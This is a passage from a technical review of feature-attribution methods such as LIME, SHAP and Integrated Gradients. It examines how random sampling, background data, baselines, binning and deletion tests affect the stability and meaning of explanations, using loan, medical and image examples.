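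The remedy creates a new problem at extremely narrow widths. With a width of 0.25, the formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of 0.9999999. For an image with 50 superpixels, only about one sample in 180,000 would have anything masked, so a run of a few hundred samples would almost always contain only copies of the original image. A regression on those copies can't show which superpixels matter.

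Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial is stable at a width of 0.25 with only 200 to 400 samples. With 1,024 samples, its Jaccard similarity was 0.998 at that width, but 0.772 at 0.5, 0.725 at 1 and 0.661 at 5. The near-perfect similarity at 0.25 may be due to a lack of variety in the samples rather than accurate scores. The paper's accuracy guarantee does not rule this out, because the number of samples it requires grows with $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at a width of 0.25.

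Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the pixels instead of masking superpixels. With 1,024 samples, its similarity between seeds was 0.91 or 0.92 at every width. It also needs no fill-in colour for masked areas, which is an advantage because LIME's top superpixels changed when Tan and colleagues switched among five solid colours and the superpixel's average colour, though seed noise may explain part of the change. But GLIME-Gauss measures the response to small changes in the pixels, whereas LIME measures the response to removing whole regions, so the two estimate different quantities.

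Tan and colleagues also asked ten people to rate how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding. GLIME averaged 3.37 out of 5 and LIME averaged 2.96. This suggests that people find GLIME's maps more sensible, though a map can look sensible and still misrepresent the model.

### Repeatable and designed samples

Fixing LIME's random seed is the simplest way to make it repeatable, but it doesn't reduce the error. For the refused applicant with runs A and B, a fixed seed might produce run B every time, and the lender would never see that another seed replaces two of the top three reasons.

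*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes LIME's random sampling. It divides the training data into clusters, finds the training row nearest to the explained input, and fits a linear surrogate to the rows in that row's cluster. Zafar and Khan tested it on three medical datasets with a random forest and a neural network, explaining one patient ten times for each dataset and model. The average Jaccard distance between LIME's explanations was 9% to 18% for the random forests and 39% to 58% for the neural networks, while the distance between DLIME's was zero in every case.

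DLIME makes no random draws, so that zero was guaranteed. Zafar and Khan did not measure how closely its surrogates match the models. They acknowledge that small datasets could make the explanations less accurate, and Tan and colleagues also warn that a cluster may give a poor local approximation.

Zafar and Khan also used only two clusters per dataset, so a patient's neighbourhood was, on average, half of the training data. In the hepatitis dataset, that left about 32 patients to fit a regression on roughly 20 features. A different sample of patients could easily change the coefficients, but rerunning the program on the same data can't reveal this.

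In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured fidelity as well as stability on eight tabular datasets. The models they explained were neural networks with four hidden layers. Their measure of fidelity was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces on perturbed samples. Their own method replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which has gradual splits instead of sharp ones.

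| Dataset | LIME | DLIME | GLIME | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

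DLIME has a perfect stability score on all eight datasets, but its fidelity is higher than LIME's on only four and lower on the other four. The test may put DLIME at a disadvantage because it uses perturbed rows, while DLIME fits its surrogate to real ones.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability by cosine similarity, which depends mainly on the largest attribution scores. LIME's stability scores were all at least 0.98, but they don't necessarily contradict Zafar and Khan, who use a different measure. Runs A and B for the refused applicant have a cosine similarity of 0.999, even though their top-three lists share only one feature.

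The neural decision tree has the highest fidelity on six datasets, but its stability falls to 0.82 on the digits dataset. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that some variation between runs improves the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That only helps a user who runs the method several times and can identify the best result, because a single run is just as likely to produce one of the worse explanations.

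Designed sampling is meant to reduce the error itself. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) choose the sample locations that should determine the surrogate's coefficients most precisely, and add a little random noise to them. With one feature, the samples form two groups, one on each side of the explained input. The program can compute the locations without calling the model, which saves money when each call is expensive.

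They tested this on a curve with one feature, explaining each of 11 points 100 times with ten samples per run and no bins or ridge penalty. At ten of the points, the weighted squared error between the surrogate and the curve was lower than with random sampling, by anywhere from almost nothing to 21%. At the other point, on the edge of the data, it was 35% higher.

Designed sampling shows a larger benefit in the correlation results. A linear surrogate with one feature is a straight line, so its correlation with the curve depends only on whether the line slopes up or down. At the point with the narrowest kernel, the average correlation was 0.39 with random sampling and 0.96 with designed sampling. This implies that the line sloped the wrong way in about 30% of runs with random sampling and almost never with designed sampling.

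That is better evidence than repeatability alone, because Stadler and colleagues compared the surrogates with the curve itself. But a model with one smooth feature is a very easy case, and they assumed that the user had already chosen a good kernel width. At some points, taking more samples increased the error. They attribute this to kernel widths at which a straight line fits the curve badly, because the explained input is always one of the samples and its influence on the fit shrinks as others are added.

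## Experiments that change only the random draws

Running SHAP again on the same model and input can return identical scores or rank a different feature first. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how often the results change. Hwang and colleagues found that the top feature often changed between runs. Conti and colleagues found SHAP almost perfectly repeatable on two of their four datasets. Patel found that altering one feature changed its scores far more than rerunning SHAP did, though the rankings hardly changed. Much of the disagreement comes from which random draws each study repeated, and the rest from how it measured the result.

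### Redrawing SHAP's background rows

Hwang and colleagues used four tabular datasets and five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two neural networks, one of them a transformer designed for tables. They gave SHAP 100 background rows, as is common in the library's tutorials, and explained each prediction five times, drawing new rows each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare. The table shows the transformer's results on three of the datasets, including Give Me Some Credit, which records whether 45,000 borrowers ran into serious payment trouble within two years.

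| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with a different leading feature | Pairs with a different top three | People whose leading feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16 | 4.4% | 28% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 30% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 49% | 67.7% |

On the fourth dataset, which concerns income, the top three changed in 24% of pairs. In German credit and diabetes, most changes were in second and third place. First place changed more often in Give Me Some Credit, where the feature with the largest average score over five runs came first in only 70% of individual runs, compared with 96% to 97% on the two smaller datasets.

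The background rows probably caused the changes in Give Me Some Credit. Hwang and colleagues' budget of 1,024 was enough to cover every coalition of the ten features, and *Simple Kernel SHAP*, a notebook in the SHAP library's documentation, describes the library's KernelSHAP as exact when there are few features. The same holds for the diabetes data, which has eight features.

German credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions. KernelSHAP evaluated only a subset of them, so the seed that Hwang and colleagues set for coalition sampling had no effect. They couldn't hold the coalitions fixed while redrawing the background rows, and both differed between runs. They therefore don't attribute all of the variation to the background.

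Another of their experiments helps separate the two because it used all 790 training rows as the background, leaving no draw of rows to vary. The top three still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks, presumably because the coalitions were still sampled. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced the changes to zero after rounding.

Coalition sampling becomes a bigger problem with many features. Hwang and colleagues also explained predictions for 84 people in a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, again with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows. The leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs, and the top three in 78% to 84%. They limited each KernelSHAP explanation to ten features, and two runs typically shared about five of them.

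The refused applicant whose two lists had no factor in common comes from the German credit data. The transformer gave this person a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. These are the results of all five runs:

| Feature | Median score | Lowest and highest score | Best and worst rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
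| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. The existing credits feature scored about 0.004 in three runs and 0.084 in another, so a lender who got the 0.084 run could have told the applicant to pay off other loans first.

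This applicant also shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1, to predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. The confident predictions usually had steadier explanations, but the pattern reversed for several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

Completeness may explain this. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset had serious payment trouble, so a confident prediction of no trouble is close to the average prediction. If the model predicts a risk of 2% and the background average is 6.7%, the ten scores must add up to −0.047. The scores computed with 100 random background rows were, on average, a Euclidean distance of 0.006 to 0.010 from those computed with the full background, or about 0.002 to 0.003 per feature. Errors of that size can easily reorder ten features that share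 such a small total. Hwang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they didn't test whether the rarity of payment trouble is the cause.

On the two smaller datasets, retraining the models with different seeds generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, and on the two larger ones it changed them less.

### Larger and better-chosen backgrounds

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), Han Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network on hospital records to predict whether intensive care patients would die, using 21 features such as age and heart rate. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each size from 100 to 1,000 rows and computed the scores with DeepExplainer, a SHAP algorithm for neural networks.

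The variance of the scores, summed over all features, fell about thirteenfold when the number of rows rose from 100 to 1,000. This is roughly in line with the tenfold fall implied by the square-root law for the standard error. The fall for individual features ranged from fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium.

Yuan and colleagues also divided the ranked features into quarters. With 100 rows, the average overlap between two runs was 0.90 in the top quarter, 0.79 and 0.83 in the middle two, and 0.95 in the bottom quarter. They conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than the ones in between. Part of this pattern results from the division into quarters, because a feature can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction but can leave a middle quarter in either. Their rankings also combine the scores of 13,476 patients, so they don't measure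 how much one patient's ranking varies.

Hwang and colleagues extended the range to 1,600 rows. For the transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many rows should cut the sampling error to a quarter, but this share fell only to about two fifths of its earlier value, which is plausible if many features were nearly tied.

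Choosing rows that resemble the full dataset, as "compress then explain" does, reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit. On German credit and diabetes, it did slightly worse than choosing rows at random.

Cluster centres from k-means gave much more repeatable scores than either method. But when Hwang and colleagues compared the resulting lists for Give Me Some Credit with lists from the full background, the top three differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison, because its totals matched between the separate runs while some of the neural networks' totals didn't:

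| Background for the decision tree | Lists whose top three differ from the full-background list |
|---|---|
| 100 random rows | 6% |
| Compress then explain | 16% |
| k-means centres | 89% |

K-means averages the people in each cluster before the model scores them, whereas the full background averages the scores afterwards. The order matters whenever features interact, as in the earlier example with a product of two features. Trees are especially sensitive to it, since moving a value slightly across a split can change the output completely. Each coordinate of a centre also moves to the nearest value observed for that feature, so the centre may have a combination of values that nobody in the data has.

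Explanations with conditional filling also vary between runs. Hwang and colleagues estimated conditional Shapley values five times for each of the 79 people in the diabetes test data, using 1,000 random draws per estimate. The leading feature changed at least once for 10.1% of people with the transformer and 12.7% with the other neural network. With marginal filling and 100 background rows, it changed for 13.9% and 16.5%. The difference is small and may not come from the conditioning, because the conditional estimates also used all 313 training rows instead of 100.

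### Keeping the background fixed

Conti and colleagues explained 50 predictions from each of four datasets and repeated every explanation 50 times. On the diabetes and customer churn datasets, SHAP's scores were identical across runs to the available decimal precision, which they attribute to a large sample size.

The identical scores imply that the background stayed the same. Conti and colleagues describe using one background dataset for both SHAP and LIME, and they don't mention redrawing it. New background rows would have changed the scores even if SHAP had evaluated every coalition, unless the model's output hardly depended on the rows. Their experiment therefore measures the variation from sampling coalitions, which may be zero on small problems.

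The contrast with Hwang and colleagues is clearest for diabetes, where both studies appear to use the same eight-feature dataset. When Hwang and colleagues used 100 freshly drawn background rows, the top three features changed in 30% of pairs. When they used all the training rows, which kept the background fixed, the top three almost never changed, in agreement with Conti and colleagues. The studies explained different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but their results don't really contradict each other.

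On their other two datasets, about heart disease and mobile phone prices, Conti and colleagues found some variation in SHAP's scores, particularly among the less important features. These datasets usually have 13 and 20 features, which make 8,192 and about a million coalitions, compared with 256 for the diabetes dataset. Coalition sampling would explain why the variation appears in the larger problems.

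LIME was less stable than SHAP throughout. Conti and colleagues compared the methods by k-stability, the length of the longest list of top features whose order stays the same across runs. For a random forest, LIME's list was at least as long as SHAP's for 36% of the heart disease predictions, 16% of the phone predictions and none of the churn or diabetes predictions.

This comparison favours SHAP because its background stayed fixed, which removed one of its main sources of randomness, while LIME had to draw new perturbed samples in every run. If SHAP had drawn new background rows each time, its advantage would probably have been smaller.

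The order of LIME's top features can be unreliable even when it is clear which features belong in the group. On the churn data, the top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of explanations, but the top four were in only about 30%. For the customers in this data, a longer, unranked list would often be safer than a shorter one.

TreeSHAP removes more randomness than fixing the background does, because it makes no random draws of its own. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports zero variance across ten TreeSHAP runs on the same input and a small variance for KernelSHAP.

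### Binning one feature

Patel compared the effect of a deliberate change with the variation across repeated runs. The model was a random forest trained on 1994 US census data to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. After training, Patel froze the forest and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin before it reached the model. Patel used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people.

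KernelSHAP used 40 background rows and 1,500 of the 4,096 coalitions. LIME used 5,000 samples, with its own binning switched off so that it wouldn't interfere with the experiment. Patel explained 120 people's predictions under each condition, three times with SHAP and five times with LIME. The table divides the median change in the age score by the noise floor, the typical change between two runs on the original data:

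| Bins for age | SHAP: change divided by noise floor | LIME: change divided by noise floor | Predictions that switched class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal widths | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal widths | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal widths | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's did in two. The predictions barely changed. Depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people had an unusually large change in SHAP's age score while their predicted class stayed the same.

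It would be easy to read this as evidence that SHAP is fragile, but Patel proves that binning changes the question SHAP answers. Let $q$ be the function that replaces an age with its bin's midpoint and leaves everything else alone, so that the binned model is $f(q(x))$. To value a coalition $S$, KernelSHAP combines the applicant's values $x_S$ with the values $b_{\bar S}$ from a background row. The age in this combined row comes from either the applicant or the background person. Binning the combined row therefore gives the same result as binning both people first and combining them afterwards:

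$$q(x_S, b_{\bar S}) = \big(q(x)_S,\; q(b)_{\bar S}\big)$$

Every coalition then has the same value in both calculations, and so the scores are equal too:

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(f \circ q;\; x, B) = \mathrm{SHAP}(f;\; q(x), q(B))$$

Here $B$ is the background. Explaining the binned model is the same as explaining the original model after changing the ages of both the person and the background people. Patel checked this for 12 people, and the largest difference was exactly zero.

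With three equal-width bins, everyone under 41.3 gets an age of 29.2, and the next bin gets 53.5. The gap between a 47-year-old and a 23-year-old hardly changes, because their ages become 53.5 and 29.2. But a 40-year-old and the same 23-year-old both get 29.2, so age scores zero in that comparison. Binning has changed the quantity being estimated, and a bigger budget would only make the estimate of this new quantity more precise.

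The same proof doesn't work for LIME, which samples on the original age scale and fits a straight line to outputs that now change in steps. Patel suggests that LIME may respond less because the line smooths over the steps. Another of Patel's possible explanations is that completeness requires a change in the prediction to appear somewhere in SHAP's scores, while the intercept of LIME's surrogate can absorb it.

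The ratios also depend on which sources of variation the noise floor includes. Patel describes a single set of 40 background rows and seeds that change the coalitions, so SHAP's floor apparently leaves out the variation that Hwang and colleagues studied. Suppose the age scores from individual background rows had a standard deviation of 0.05. With 40 rows, the standard error would be $0.05/\sqrt{40} = 0.008$, and two runs with fresh rows would typically differ by about 0.0075, compared with the actual floor of 0.00036. Only the median change with three equal-width bins, 0.0215, would still exceed this larger floor. The standard deviation is assumed, but the example shows that "six out of six" may hold only for users who keep the same background.

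The number of conditions in which LIME's change exceeds its floor, two out of six, similarly depends on the sample budget. Taking 25 times as many samples should reduce the floor to a fifth. If the measured changes stayed about the same, four of the six conditions would then exceed it.

### When scores and rankings disagree

Hwang and colleagues saw rankings change but found almost no large changes in scores, as measured by Euclidean distance. Patel found large changes in scores but little change in rankings. The two studies used very different standards for what counts as a large change in scores.

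Hwang and colleagues set their threshold using a random model, which gives a Euclidean distance of 0.125 for the ten features of Give Me Some Credit. The average distance between scores from 100 random rows and scores from the full background was at most 0.010. Because the threshold was at least 12 times this average, finding almost no distances above it is little evidence that the scores were steady enough to use.

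Patel compared changes with SHAP's own run-to-run variation, which was tiny. For 12 features, the random model would give a threshold of about 0.129, six times the largest median change in the age score. The other study's Euclidean test would probably not have detected the change that was 59 times the noise floor.

Patel reports a median top-three overlap of 1.00 in every condition, which means only that at least half of the comparisons in each condition had identical top threes. In Give Me Some Credit, 51% of pairs did, barely enough for a median of 1.00. The medians alone make both sets of explanations look perfectly stable.

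Patel's other ranking measure was the Spearman correlation, whose median never fell below 0.979. With 12 features, swapping two adjacent features gives a correlation of 0.993, and moving one feature past two others gives 0.979. Binning mainly affects one feature, so the correlation over the whole list should stay high even if that feature moves noticeably. With three equal-width bins, age did change rank for 80% of people under SHAP. Redrawing the background, by contrast, can change all the scores at once.

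The gaps between scores also matter, as runs A and B for the refused applicant showed. Conti and colleagues tested this on artificial data, using LIME to explain random forests trained on features whose true importance they controlled. When they moved the true importances closer together, the reliable part of the ranking became shorter.

Two experiments with LIME on images show how much the results can depend on which ranks are compared. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed and redrawing the masks. Kendall's W averaged 0.889, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.88 between pairs of runs.

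Telnoff, Boros and colleagues ran a similar test on scanned invoices, budgets and forms in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026). With Quickshift, the LIME library's default way of making superpixels, the average Spearman correlation between runs was only 0.43. The two experiments used different images, models and kernel settings, and they also compared different sets of superpixels. Lindl and colleagues compared only the ten with the largest average scores, while Telnoff and colleagues ranked every region on the page, many of which probably scored close to zero and so were ordered mostly by noise.

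Their other results support this explanation. They used text-recognition software to draw a box around each piece of text, then divided the rest of the page with a grid. As the grid became finer, the rankings became less repeatable:

| Regions on the page | Average Spearman correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 |
| Text boxes and a 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 |
| Text boxes and a 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 |
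| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 |

A 4 × 4 grid without text boxes was the most repeatable, with a correlation of 0.98, but it wasn't the most accurate. Text boxes alone had a correlation of 0.93 and did better on both the insertion and deletion tests.

Lindl and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used a generative model to fill LIME's masked superpixels with a plausible background instead of a flat colour. This improved their measure of explanation quality but lowered Kendall's W to 0.852, and an older generative model lowered it to 0.723. They suggest that the painted content varies with which other superpixels are masked. That would add interactions that a linear surrogate can't fit, and so increase the sampling error for the same number of samples.

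## Choosing settings when no correct explanation is known

A user can check whether a sample is large enough by repeating the calculation with a larger one. In the bike-rental example, Merrick and Taly first compared the hour being explained with 100 random background rows. The hour-of-day feature received an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. When they used the full test set as the background, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1, so the first estimate of −10 was far too low.

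Taking more samples can't settle the choice of a baseline, a kernel width or a number of bins, because each choice defines a different quantity to estimate. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that nobody knows what a correct attribution for a real network looks like. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) finds that none of the usual ways to represent an absent feature is more broadly applicable than the others. For kernel width, *BayLIME* (2020), which describes a Bayesian version of LIME, says the best strategy for now is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, but adds that this invites bias. A lender who does this will tend to keep whichever width confirms what they already believe about the model.

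These settings need some other defence, and researchers have proposed several.

### Matching the question

Merrick and Taly's advice to start from a contrast leaves the choice of reference to whoever asks for the explanation. Their refused borrower could ask why the model predicted a risk of 0.28, or why it did so when it gave accepted applicants much lower risks. The two questions have different answers:

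| Reference | Average risk | Recent accounts | Address | Debt ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The confidence intervals are at most ±0.0007, so sampling error can't explain the differences. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that credit score, income and debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

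This criterion is appealing partly because people who know nothing about machine learning can apply it. The borrower may not understand a Shapley value, but they can say whether they wanted to be compared with everyone or with the people who got loans.

The question rarely settles every choice, though. The scores in the second row explain the whole difference between 0.05 and 0.28, but the borrower only needed to get below the cutoff, which is higher than the average risk of the people who passed. Someone who wants to know what kept them from passing might prefer a comparison with people near the cutoff, and Hentschel allows for such a reference. Even then, there is a choice of which people near the cutoff to use. Sudjianto and Burakov tried two groups of people who had narrowly passed, and the leading reasons differed between the two comparisons for 32% of the refusals.

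The question also does little to determine how to fill in absent features, and it is hard to express in tabular LIME. LIME compares each feature's bin with the other bins, one feature at a time, so it can't use a group of real people as the comparison. If the lender chooses the question, it can choose one that hides a problem, such as a comparison with people of the same age.

### Recovering known answers

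Users can also find faults in the settings by testing them on a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known. If tabular LIME gives no importance to a feature that a linear model uses, as it did with five bins, users have a strong reason to distrust those bins on any model.

But even a known formula doesn't have a known attribution until someone picks a reference. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on simulated data in which the outcome was

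$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$$

The first feature averages 0 and the second averages 2. With a baseline of zeros, IG gave the second feature an average score of about 2. With the feature averages as the baseline, its scores centred on zero. If the network has learned the formula perfectly, then for a row with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, the second feature scores twice as high as the first under the zero baseline and scores zero under the average baseline. Koenen and Wright treat these as answers to different questions, which seems right. The simulation can test whether a program computes each answer correctly, but not which answer the user should want.

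Passing a test on a simple model is also weak evidence that a setting will work on a complicated one. Every kernel width passes on a linear model, yet in the earlier loan example the score for loan size changed sign between the default width and a width of 0.5. Using the mean input as a baseline also passes on a linear model but can fail on other models. A synthetic model with the same interactions as the real one would provide a more demanding test, but a user who knew those interactions would have less need for an explanation.

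### Shifting the inputs

Some changes to the data shouldn't affect an explanation, such as recording a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used such a change to test explanation methods. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1. Then they made a copy that takes values between −1 and 0, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to compensate. The two networks have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

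IG produced identical maps for the two networks when the baseline was a black image, with every pixel set to the lowest value in the data. With a baseline of all zeros, the maps differed. Kindermans and colleagues count this difference as a failure because the shift does not affect the model's predictions.

The obvious reply is that the baseline should shift too. Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. If $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for a shift $m$, and the baseline moves along with the input, then the shift cancels:

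$$\big[(x_i + m_i) - (x'_i + m_i)\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;=\; (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here the slopes of $f_2$ along the shifted line equal those of $f_1$ along the original line at every point. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) makes this reply and confirms it by experiment, objecting that the original comparison was unfair because the black baseline moved with the data while the zero baseline stayed fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi build the same idea into an axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when the input, the baseline and the model all change units together. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates this with two temperature scales, on which the input and baseline must represent the same absolute temperatures.

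Suppose a model's output is twice the temperature in Celsius. At 30°C, with a baseline of 0°C, the score is 60. In Fahrenheit the input is 86 and the matching baseline is 32, which again gives 60. A user who keeps the number 0 as the baseline gets 95.6, because 0°F is much colder than 0°C.

The reply also covers another experiment in the paper, in which Kindermans and colleagues added a faint hand-drawn cat to every image and again adjusted the network to cancel it out. The IG maps for a digit then showed the cat, with both the black and the zero baseline. After this change, the equivalent of the old black baseline is a black image plus the cat, and with that baseline the cat would disappear from the map.

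The warning still applies to baselines that users define by a number, because the number's meaning depends on how the data are scaled. "All zeros" means no income if the data are in dollars, the lowest income in the data if they have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the average income if they have been standardized. Chen and colleagues point out a similar problem with categories. Suppose a linear model adds 2 to the output for men. With a baseline of zero, a man's score for gender is 2 if the data code men as 1, and 0 if they code men as 0. With the average as the baseline, and equal numbers of men and women, his score is 1 under either coding. Kindermans and colleagues worry most about data such as audio, where nobody would notice a distortion equivalent to a cat in an image.

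A reference drawn from the data avoids the problem because it moves whenever the data do. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) repeated the shift test on synthetic climate-style data, and Deep SHAP passed for this reason. But using the average applicant, the approved applicants or the poorest applicant as the reference would also pass. Tabular LIME would pass with any number of quantile bins, since an income falls in the same bin whether it is recorded in dollars or in thousands of dollars. The test can rule out a carelessly defined reference, but many incompatible references still pass.

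### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the top-ranked features and has to replace them with something, so it needs a reference of its own.

In a linear model, it is possible to work out exactly which ranking will win. If the test replaces feature $i$ with the value $r_i$, the output falls by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. Let $u_k$ be the feature that the test replaces at step $k$. The deletion score adds up the outputs after each step, and lower is better:

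$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d} (d-k+1)\, w_{u_k}(x_{u_k} - r_{u_k})$$

The first replacement counts $d$ times and the last counts once, so the best ranking puts the features with the largest $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ first. That product is the attribution that IG and marginal SHAP give when their reference is $r$. If an explanation's reference matches the test's replacement values, no other ranking can therefore score better.

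The lender who adds income to savings shows this in numbers. For the applicant at (5, 3), income ranked first against the average applicant (4, 5), and savings ranked first against the average approved one (7, 4). The table gives the deletion score of each ranking:

| Values the test fills in | Income deleted first | Savings deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 16 | 19 |
| Average approved applicant | 21 | 20 |

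Each explanation scores best on the test that uses the same reference, as marginal filling did in Chen, Janizek and colleagues' loan experiment. This may also be why the blurred baseline scored so well when the test blurred the pixels.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved the case in which the test fills in zeros. Methods that rank features by weight times value then win, including IG with a zero baseline. The paper also considers a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, and concludes that methods that rank pixels by weight alone win. That second proof seems to have a sign error. The noise brightens pixels on average, so perturbing the pixels with the largest positive weights raises the output, and ranking them first gives the worst deletion score. That ranking would be best if the noise darkened pixels. The paper's main conclusion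 still holds, because under either kind of noise the best order depends only on the weights, not on the pixel values.

They found the same dependence in ResNet50, an image classifier, using 11 replacement schemes that included zeros, averages, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed substantially between schemes. The insertion ranking, which they computed from 14,000 explanations, changed much less.

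That steadiness is less reassuring than it looks because the insertion test starts from an image in which every pixel has been replaced, so most of the test uses images unlike anything in the network's training data. About 80% of the insertion score came from such images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. A method can therefore do well on insertion by quickly making the image look normal again, even if it hasn't found the pixels that matter for the prediction.

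Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't make rankings consistent either. Earlier researchers had proposed it for that purpose, but Picard and colleagues found that the rankings of 12 attribution methods still changed across 10 replacement schemes. Kim and colleagues' DiffID is the same difference, so a comparison of IG baselines by DiffID depends on the values it uses to replace pixels.

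Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove information without producing a strange image. The existing schemes that removed more information also produced stranger images. Using a generative model to fill in plausible content can leave the information in place: if a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model replaces snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that produces zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This gave a better balance, but the image is still a reference, and the linear calculation suggests that it will favour attributions that use a similar one.

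Retraining the model on data with the top features removed avoids the strange inputs, but it tests a different model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of two strongly correlated features, only one of which the original model uses. An attribution that correctly identifies that feature will score badly, because the retrained model will use the other feature instead.

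A deletion test is still useful when the replacement value is meaningful to the reader. For example, if an explanation compares a refused applicant with an accepted one, replacing the refused applicant's debt with the accepted applicant's is a sensible way to check it. The test is then justified only if there is a good reason to compare those two applicants.

### Stability

A program that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable, so stability can't justify a setting by itself. Hentschel's experiment with handwritten digits shows the same thing with real references. Hentschel measured how far each background's average prediction was from a neutral one, then rebuilt the background repeatedly and recorded how many of the ten highest-scoring pixels stayed the same:

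| Background | Distance from neutral prediction | Top-ten overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 | 100% |
| Mean image | 0.83 | 100% |
| 100 random training images | 0.27 | 92% |
| 100 images chosen for neutral predictions | 0.16 | 100% |

Three of the four baseline images involve no random draws, so their overlap had to be 100%. The black image is as stable as the images that Hentschel recommends, even though it is the furthest from neutral.

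The same objection applies to stability across settings. *BayLIME* measures how much an explanation changes when the kernel width changes, and a method that ignored the model would get a perfect score. Low sensitivity supports an explanation only if separate evidence shows that the explanation reflects the model's behavior.

Stability is more informative once the target quantity is fixed, because large variation between runs then means that at least some of them are wrong. But distance from the full-data scores is a better measure when it is feasible to compute, because scores can be repeatable but inaccurate, as the k-means scores were.

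### Local fit and OptiLIME

LIME's surrogate is meant to approximate the model near the explained input. A user can therefore judge LIME's settings by measuring how good that approximation is, a natural criterion that SHAP and IG lack. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) uses this criterion to choose the kernel width.

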